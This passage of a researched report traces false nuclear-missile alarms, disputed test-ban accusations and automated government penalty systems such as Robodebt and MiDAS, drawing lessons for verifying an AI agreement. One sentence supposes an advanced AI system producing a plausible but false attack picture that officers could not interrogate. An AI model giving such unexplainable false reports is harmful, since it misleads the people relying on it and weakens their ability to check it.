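The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting and the Soviet concern reasonable. He also wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

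NORAD could have avoided the mistake by running tests on a separate computer. It had asked for one, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of these zeros with 2s at random, so each command post received different numbers.

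On 28 May, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup post's display briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate. On 3 June, false numbers appeared repeatedly. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructed that night's events in 2023 on his website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, from accounts that do not fully agree. The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time.

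| Time | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | SAC sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared | Crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
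| 2:39 | Pentagon: soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles that have already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

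The officers had reason to doubt the numbers. The sensors had detected nothing, the displays at different posts disagreed, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Department of Defense memo that Brown sent to Carter four days later, adds that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false totals, so the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false. NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers because its data arrived by another route. Its staff could therefore tell the others that there was no attack, but they could not see what was alarming them.

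The response escalated even after NORAD judged the data false. Hart and Goldwater explain the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous, since NORAD had made its judgement nine minutes before the conference was called. Calling the conference set off a standard procedure, and the Pacific Command's aircraft took off 11 minutes after NORAD's judgement and stayed in the air for several hours.

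Podvig concludes that the officers followed their checklists too readily. He suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the display might have helped. Laboratory experiments have also found that people rely too much on machines, but these officers doubted the computer and the procedure continued anyway.

Starting the bombers' engines was easier to justify. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter that the United States had once always kept some armed bombers in the air. With the bombers now on the ground, crews had to prepare to leave at any warning, however unlikely, or risk losing the aircraft. Starting the engines took little effort and was easy to reverse.

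The risk of that step also depended on how the Soviet Union interpreted it. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American preparations on their own warning systems and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. An American official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### The first repair fails

After the alarm on 3 June, NORAD added software to stop the error from happening again. It also returned its computers to that night's configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and the new software did not stop the false messages. Displays at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,000 missiles, those at the backup post showed 2,020, and those at the Pentagon showed 6.

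The Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false warnings. A missile display conference dismissed the attack within four minutes of the first false number, but the Strategic Air Command took another 13 minutes to end its alert. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

The permanent repairs went well beyond replacing the chip.

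| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| Tests ran on the live warning computers | A separate test centre |
| The line check looked like an attack warning | A plain message about the state of the line |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages and an alarm whenever a real warning went out |
| Nothing checked the messages for errors | Software to compare each message with the original data |
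| Bomber crews responded to any warning | A comparison with direct sensor data first, under most conditions |
| Command posts had conflicting information | A telephone line that was always open |

After the change, bomber crews needed independent confirmation before acting on a warning, whereas a lack of confirmation had previously been only a reason for doubt. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the Strategic Air Command would now wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the data came directly from the sensors. This made an unnecessary alert less likely but could delay the bombers' escape in a real attack.

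Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who judged whether an attack was under way remain separate from those who would respond to it. The two tasks required different kinds of judgement, both under extreme pressure, but an automated enforcer is designed to perform them together.

Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false warnings still occurred five years after the repairs. The command posts' computers also processed data differently, so they could reach different conclusions from the same readings. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980 but resolved only about half of the differences.

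Bowsher said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", while Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. Both could be right, since starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of sending it to attack. But within 18 seconds of the first error, the Strategic Air Command's display showed a 200-missile attack, which an automatic response linked to the display could have acted on.

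Random numbers were also relatively easy to disbelieve. Podvig asks what would have happened if an advanced AI system had produced the display instead. Its false picture of an attack might have been consistent and plausible, and a call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there understood how the system had reached its conclusion.

### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm came from a sensor on its Oko satellites, which carried infrared telescopes designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles leaving American bases. Ground radars could give Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. For much of that extra time, the radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack.

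*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably went wrong shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Nine satellites in elongated orbits monitored the missile fields in turn. They viewed the fields across the edge of the Earth at a very shallow angle, so infrared light from the ground passed through a great deal of air. The air absorbed most of that light, which kept reflected sunlight from overwhelming the sensors.

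That night, the satellite on duty, a missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. Any high clouds over the base would have been above most of the air that absorbs sunlight, and at that angle they could have reflected it towards the satellite like mirrors. The satellite system reported one launch, then four more as other clouds caught the light. Sunlight reaching one satellite explained all five reports, so they were not independent evidence.

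Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked the satellites' warnings, reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He later believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for flaws in the equipment.

Petrov's reasoning was right that night, but it would be a poor general rule. The simulated attack of November 1979 was as large as a real one would have been, so the same reasoning would have suggested it was real. The rule would be even less useful for an AI agreement, since a government that wanted to cheat might well start with a single hidden training run.

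The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a fixed position above the Atlantic. It still looked for the same physical signal, but the sun could not produce mirror-like reflections towards both the old and new viewpoints at once, so reflections could no longer cause simultaneous false alarms from both.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

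In a 2022 post on Russian strategic nuclear forces, Podvig disputed the common claim that Petrov saved the world, because it assumes the Soviet Union was ready to launch its missiles as soon as it received a warning. Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate. During the 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory.

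The decision was not Petrov's to make either. The computer automatically sent a serious alarm up the chain of command. At least three command centres were above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig thinks that one of them would certainly have recognised the error. If none had, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to make retaliation possible.

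The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a more dismissive Russian account, supports the same conclusion. In it, the retired general Vasily Lata says that the satellites were still on trial and were not yet part of the system for deciding on a response. The main warning centre also had to compare their reports with those from other sensors. The article adds that Petrov's story changed between interviews.

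Podvig's argument about Soviet strategy is persuasive, but his certainty that someone would have caught the error is harder to justify. He admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The designers were proud that a computer rather than a person assessed each launch, so Petrov needed courage to contradict the system. The later checks might have been less independent than they appeared, because a confident report from Petrov would have influenced the people above him.

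That reassurance applies less well to the American alarms. According to the National Security Archive, the scholar Bruce Blair argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching missiles before a Soviet strike had finished. A country that waits for explosions before it retaliates is better protected from its own computers' errors than one prepared to act on a warning.

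### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from northern Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

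Norway had notified other governments of the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Under an AI agreement, declaring a large job in advance would likewise not protect a data centre's operator from a false alarm if the declaration never reached the people who assessed the alarms.

### How much the record can prove

Independent sensors and a few extra minutes stopped most of these errors, but the sensors have to work. Headlines in the *Blog archive* of Russian strategic nuclear forces reported in March 2025 that Russia seemed to have only three early-warning satellites left, and in December that this part of the system was "not in good shape".

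Much of the evidence is still secret. The public did not learn of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 until about 2012. In January 2025, the US government released the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo on the new warning procedures, but withheld the procedures themselves. Less is known about the Soviet side. Even the 1970s Soviet error that Podvig compares to the American simulation survives only as a brief mention in a semi-official history.

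The accounts also conflict on important points. The GAO lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, but according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, officers dealt with the alarm without one. In one story, Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 incoming missiles, and called again to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski was due to phone the president. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to June 1980.

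The outcomes may also have depended on luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American errors could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The chance of overlap with a missile test can be roughly estimated from the 69 possible threats that sensors picked up in the first half of 1980. If these came at random, there was about a 1 in 120 chance that one would begin during the 32 minutes of false displays on 3 June. Such an overlap is unlikely for any single error but becomes a serious possibility over many errors.

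There were only six serious cases, the four threat assessment conferences and the alarms of 1983 and 1995, which is too few to estimate how often people would fail to catch an error. None led to war, but even if each had carried a 39% chance of war, there would have been a 5% chance of that result. The other safeguards suggest that the real risk was much lower than 39%, but the six outcomes alone cannot establish this. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to study the record.

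A treaty body could learn more from its mistakes than a missile-warning system could, because the operator of a wrongly disabled data centre could complain. The treaty body would also need to record the false alarms that people caught in time, including those its own computers caused.

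## Case histories: treaty accusations that were wrong or never settled

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the closest working example of automated treaty monitoring and records the errors its computers make. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but the monitoring network has operated for more than 25 years. The CTBTO (2026) counts 307 working facilities out of a planned 337.

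### From a tremor to a reviewed bulletin

The network's sensors record waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012) explains that these traces can prove that a nuclear explosion took place, since many of them come only from nuclear fission. But a country that wanted to hide a test would probably hold it underground, where seismometers are the best way to locate it.

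At each seismic station, software compares the strength of ground motion over a short period with its strength over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. Another program, Global Association, then searches for times and places of origin that fit the detections at several stations. Each match becomes an event on an automatic list. The data centre produces three of these lists, one, four and six hours after the data arrive, each using more data than the last.

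Analysts review the six-hour list, rejecting events that the software assembled from unrelated signals, correcting the timing of others, separating merged events and searching for missed ones. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Each event in the bulletin needs at least three stations, while an automatic event can rest on only two. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues report in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* that the centre aims to publish the bulletin within ten days, and will have two days once the treaty is in force.

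Procopio, Young and Lewis report in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness* that analysts rejected 53% of the 421,244 automatic events between 1999 and 2009, and 85% of those based on two stations. Some of the rejected events were probably real tremors too small for the bulletin, and analysts keep these on a separate list. The designers accepted a high rejection rate because missing an important signal would be far worse than checking a false one.

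The software also misses real events. Analysts added 13% of the events in the 1999 to 2009 bulletins by hand. Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, describe a magnitude 4.4 event in South America that eight seismic stations recorded. The software put it on the one-hour list, but having misidentified the type of wave at all but one station, dropped it from the next two lists, and an analyst had to restore it.

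None of these errors is a false alarm about a violation, because the automatic lists do not identify what caused an event. After the review, more software screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear. Its most effective test compares waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along the surface. An explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong interior waves. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report that this process screens out 32% of events. Another 35% are too small to consider and 19% have insufficient data, which leaves 14%.

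The bulletin has averaged about 87 events a day since 1999, so about 12 a day would remain after screening. North Korea's six nuclear tests are the only ones any country has declared this century. An automated enforcer that treated every remaining event as a nuclear test would therefore make thousands of false accusations a year.

The CTBTO reports events and supplies the data to its member states, but it makes no accusations. The member states decide whether someone has broken the treaty.

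### What machine learning changed

Analysts at the data centre have used a machine-learning program called NET-VISA since January 2018. It uses their past bulletins to estimate how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, and how often each station records false signals. It then calculates a likelihood ratio for each possible event, which measures how strongly the readings support it. The ratio is lower if a station that should have detected the event did not.

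Between July 2018 and July 2019, the older software missed 30% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, and NET-VISA missed 14%. But the share of automatic events that did not appear in the bulletin fell only from 56% to 53%. Engineers tuned NET-VISA to give a false event one tenth the weight of a missed one. That weighting is sensible when an analyst checks every event, but it would be a poor choice for a system that imposed penalties.

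The bulletin is also an imperfect standard. *Machine Learning at the CTBTO* (Le Bras, Russell and colleagues, 2011) points out that analysts start from the older software's list, which biases the comparison in that software's favour. For one week in Central Asia, the paper compares the analysts' events and NET-VISA's with a regional catalogue of 101 events. The catalogue confirmed 35 of the analysts' 74 events and 50 of NET-VISA's 166. NET-VISA had found more confirmed events, but most of its reports had no match.

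Le Bras and colleagues also tested a program that predicted which automatic events analysts would reject. It was right more than 80% of the time with recent training data, but its performance fell by 25% to 30% when the data were years old, because the CTBTO had since changed the set of stations. Rahman and Tajdari's software for recognising AI training had a similar problem with unfamiliar chips.

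A newer classifier, described in *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, identified more than 72% of the false events on the one-hour list while wrongly flagging 5% of the valid ones. Automatically deleting everything it flagged would remove one real event in 20, so the paper suggests using it to support analysts. Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least a fifth of the analysts' workload exceeds what the staff can handle, and outside helpers are often brought in.

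### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test ban the year before. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) reports that a prototype of the data centre, then in Virginia, located the tremor automatically about an hour later, even though the nearest station was out of service. Within days, analysts published a similar location, under the Kara Sea about 100 km from the test site.

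CIA analysts nevertheless told senior officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Russia was probably conducting weapons-related tests on the island that month. The *Washington Times* published the accusation 12 days after the tremor, and spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments said the event had "explosive characteristics".

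Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology. No penalty followed. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate for approval in September, and some critics cited the tremor as evidence that nobody could verify a ban.

The location was the strongest evidence against a test. The water there is about 400 metres deep, and a nuclear test beneath it would have needed a huge and visible drilling operation. A station in Finland, outside the treaty network, provided an independent check on the location. Pressure waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990, which put the source roughly 80 km farther from the station than the test site was. The shear waves were also relatively strong, as they are in earthquakes, and an aftershock followed four hours later.

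Nilsen (1997) reported that a classified US Air Force study had reached the same conclusion by 19 September. The government as a whole took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion. Even then, the CIA had not decided whether the event was an earthquake or a conventional explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

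In this case the automatic system correctly placed the tremor at sea within an hour. By 2012 the CTBTO was using offshore location as one of its screening criteria. People made the error, and secrecy prolonged it. Officials withdrew permission for the prototype centre's director to present the data at a research meeting in September, where about 200 specialists could have examined them.

### Lop Nur, June 2020

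At 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, the network detected two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, in the region of Lop Nur, where China used to test nuclear weapons. They attracted little public attention until 6 February 2026, when the US under-secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on the day of the tremors and concealing it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban, which both countries have signed but not ratified.

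The CTBTO (2026) stated the same day that it had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analyses had not changed this. Eleven days later, it gave details of the two tremors. Both were far smaller than an explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest that the network can identify as consistent with a nuclear test, so these data alone could not show what had caused them. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first could easily have thought that it cleared China.

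Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, argued that the signal almost certainly came from a single explosion, citing a magnitude 2.75 reading from a station in Kazakhstan. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the ratio of pressure to shear waves fits an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so he thought a natural event was still possible. The ratio was more convincing in 1997, when the location and the aftershock supported the same conclusion. In this case the location is also uncertain, and the CTBTO's estimates for the two tremors are about 60 km apart.

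The accusation also depends on decoupling, which is setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Dando estimated that a blast producing this signal would have been equivalent to perhaps tens of tons of TNT without decoupling, but could have reached hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it. American and Soviet experiments showed that decoupling works. But once an accuser assumes that a test was muffled, a weak signal no longer counts against the accusation, and it is hard to think of a seismic reading that would clear China.

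A more sensitive search produces more candidate events. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of the network's data for waveforms that resembled those of past events and found 30 automatic events in the region, where the reviewed bulletin had only one. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry, but analysts would have to review them before anyone could rely on them. The event in the bulletin occurred more than an hour after the alleged test, and Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for one.

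Proof of an explosion would not be proof of a violation, because the treaty bans only nuclear explosions. For example, the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

The accusation carried no formal penalty, but it could weaken restraint on testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to this just before he accused China. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings. An on-site inspection might help, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

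### Uranium particles in Iran

In 2003, IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces for samples at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant, and at a workshop in Tehran. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in the samples. Iran had declared no such material and had at first denied enriching any uranium. American officials cited the particles as evidence that Iran was secretly making material for a bomb.

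Iran said the particles had arrived on used centrifuge parts bought through foreign middlemen. Its credibility was poor and worsened in October 2003, when it admitted testing centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. But those tests were too small to account for the highly enriched particles.

More swipe samples from Iran would only have found more of the same particles. The useful evidence came from Pakistan, where the parts had originated. In 2005, Pakistan let the IAEA examine centrifuge components of the same kind. That September, the agency reported that the results on balance supported Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. It still could not explain all the contamination, especially the particles of low-enriched uranium.

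The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance the same month, because Iran had concealed nuclear material and activities for years. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, after Iran refused to suspend enrichment. The sanctions were lifted in 2016 and returned in 2025. If the laboratory result had triggered sanctions in 2003, that would still have been erroneous enforcement, because Iran had probably not committed the violation alleged, and the penalty would have been based on a much more serious offence than the evidence supported.

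The agency resolved a similar question faster in 2023. Inspectors found particles enriched to almost 84% at a plant that Iran had declared was enriching to 60%. Iran blamed brief fluctuations while it was changing how the centrifuges were connected. Regular access to the plant helped the IAEA investigate, and after about four months it had no further questions.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

American and British officials combined many signals in their case against Iraq, including aluminium tubes that might have suited centrifuges, an alleged attempt to buy uranium from Niger, an informant's description of mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and satellite images of trucks at suspected chemical-weapons sites. Iraq also could not document that it had destroyed all the weapons it made before 1991. This gap in the records was much like material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, except that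 Iraq had a history of deceiving inspectors.

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented much of this evidence to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November and were able to check some of it. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the council on 14 February that the truck movements might have been routine. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets and that the documents about Niger were not authentic.

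The inspectors could not declare Iraq innocent either. Blix still had questions about the missing weapons, and his team had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq was destroying them under the team's supervision. Both men wanted more time, but the United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March.

The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country. In the autumn of 2004, about 18 months after the invasion, it reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

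The decisive error came from outside the monitoring body. The inspectors had made their doubts public before the war, but the governments that chose to invade did not need their agreement, so more accurate instruments would not have solved this problem.

An automated monitor could still repeat some of the intelligence agencies' mistakes. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had thought activity at suspected chemical-weapons sites was increasing, when American satellites had only been photographing the sites more often. The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from one informant, so the many reports that repeated it shared the same source of error.

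### Which evidence decided, and when it came

| Case | Time until correction | Deciding evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Sea | Days for seismologists, over two months for the US government | Location and a station outside the network | None |
| Lop Nur | Not settled | None so far | No formal penalty |
| Iran | About two years | Centrifuge parts from Pakistan | Sanctions afterwards, on other grounds |
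| Iraq | About 18 months after the invasion | A search of the country | War before the correction |

A fixed delay before any penalty would have helped in some of these cases. Ninety days would probably have been enough to settle the Kara Sea case, but not the case of the particles in Iran. A better rule might delay penalties until the outstanding evidence is in, up to a limit so that a violator could not prolong the delay indefinitely. The Security Council had no such rule for Iraq, and it could not have forced the United States to follow one.

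The evidence that corrected the errors came from outside the original data, sometimes from those who had no duty to supply it. Pakistan, for example, could have refused to share its centrifuge parts. An AI agreement that required operators to save their job records could also require chip suppliers and cloud customers to keep their own records.

Outsiders can also check seismic evidence more easily than they could check evidence from AI monitoring. Richards and Kim counted more than 10,000 seismic stations around the world in 1997, many run by researchers, so independent seismologists could check and dispute the US government's Kara Sea accusation. A data centre's power readings and job records are confidential. If only the accuser and the accused could see them, independent experts would be unable to check an accusation in the same way.

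These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often accusations are wrong. Analysts rejected more than 220,000 automatic events in roughly the test-ban network's first decade, and hardly anyone outside the data centre heard about them. The Kara Sea tremor became known because a newspaper published the suspicion. The record also omits false accusations that no one has found to be false.

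Some of these cases could also change. Some of the particles in Iran were never fully explained. If new evidence showed that China did conduct a nuclear test in June 2020, Lop Nur would change from a doubtful accusation to a violation that the network recorded but could not identify.

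## Automated penalties in domestic government

Some domestic agencies have let software penalise citizens directly, whereas governments in the treaty disputes decided for themselves how to respond to an accusation. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in the US state of Michigan made so many mistakes that courts, auditors and public inquiries investigated them. The two cases show that a wrongful penalty can last for years even in a country with independent courts and a free press. Like the treaty disputes, they are well-known failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often errors happen.

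### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on recipients' fortnightly earnings, which they have to report. Employers give the tax office a total for a longer period, often a whole year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the two figures automatically. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. If this average was more than the person had reported, the department wrote to ask for an explanation. If the person did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software used the average to calculate a debt.

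Two accurate records can produce a false debt. Suppose, to simplify, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other half and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
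|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |

The software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. Robodebt's 10% penalty raises the debt to A$6,435, almost all of the A$6,500 she received.

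The same rule can miss a real overpayment. If a man on the benefit all year earns A$2,600 in one fortnight and hides it, he receives A$500 too much. But his income averages A$100 a fortnight, so under the rule he owes nothing. Australia's acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, confirmed in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that averaging worked in some people's favour.

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Glenn reports that it found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They could order employers to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in a year, stopped asking employers for pay records and left recipients to find them.

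Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first class-action settlement. All these debts relied at least partly on income averaging, and the government later admitted that they had no proper legal basis.

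Nobody measured how many of the debts were wrong. Glenn explained that the 20% error rate critics quoted was the share of cases in which the department contacted someone and then raised no debt. Those people had cleared themselves in time, so the wrongful debts were among the other 80%. A royal commission later examined the 2015 pilot. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, it concluded that about 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

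Some people did owe money. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action were ineligible for a payment, largely because officials had worked out their debts from payslips and bank statements. A mismatch was often a good reason to ask questions, but poor evidence of a debt.

### Five years to a refund

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. By early 2017, newspapers were reporting many false debts, and Glenn investigated. He concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, but they were accurate only in the sense that the software had done the arithmetic correctly. Officials had also misled his office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had misled it intentionally, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for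 ministers.

The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it broke the law. Two months later, the government conceded a test case. Refunds began in July 2020, five years after the scheme started.

The first settlement added A$112 million, which the administrators shared out much like interest on the money taken. Documents that emerged from the royal commission led to a second settlement, for A$475 million, which the court approved in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). People who had repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without further proof or apply for more by documenting their losses. The second settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a relative died, if a debt had contributed to the death. The last payments are due in July 2028.

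The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion.

### MiDAS: findings of fraud without a person

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment insurance. Government Technology reports that it decided fraud cases, some dating back to 2007, without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. Fraud is a more serious accusation than an overpayment because it means the person deliberately misled the agency, but MiDAS could infer fraud from figures that did not match.

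Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She had to report weekly earnings, so she divided each payment in half, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $150 one week and $250 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for both. The two-week totals would match, but MiDAS found fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until the end.

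The usual error rate comes from the state's own reviews. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the agency re-examined 22,427 of them, all decided by the computer alone, and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. This is the share of re-examined accusations that were false, not the false-alarm probability. A finding of no fraud also doesn't mean that the agency had paid the person correctly, since an honest mistake can cause an overpayment too.

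The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, it had originally averaged wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. The lower error rate suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although the cases they handled may already have been different. Staff involvement was still a weak safeguard, since nearly half of the reviewed findings were wrong.

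In August 2017, the agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them. 70% is therefore a fairer figure for MiDAS as a whole than 93%.

The University of Michigan (2024) estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Anyone accused had to repay their benefits and could also be fined up to four times the amount. The governor's office at first said that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old, but Michigan Public (2016) reported that federal officials disagreed for cases in which the agency had broken federal rules. The state refunded $20.8 million in 2017 and later agreed to a $20 million settlement. According to the University of Michigan, those wrongly accused waited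 nearly nine years for the settlement.

### Dutch childcare benefits: a small fault and a full repayment

The Dutch tax office could make parents repay an entire childcare allowance for minor mistakes, such as sending in documents late. Under such a rule, a parent who could not document €200 of a €10,000 allowance would owe all €10,000. A parliamentary inquiry found that about 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros after false accusations of fraud (Reuters, 2021). The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each family at least €30,000. An algorithm had helped select people for checks, but officials and judges upheld the penalties. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the country's highest administrative court kept approving the "all or nothing approach" after its effects were known. More accurate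 detection would not have solved the problem, because the penalty was excessive even for parents who had made a mistake.

NL Times (2026) reported that the compensation scheme then paid about 20,000 parents who were not entitled to the money. Officials had assumed that their records of letters sent were incomplete, so they believed parents who said that no letter had arrived.

### Why the errors lasted

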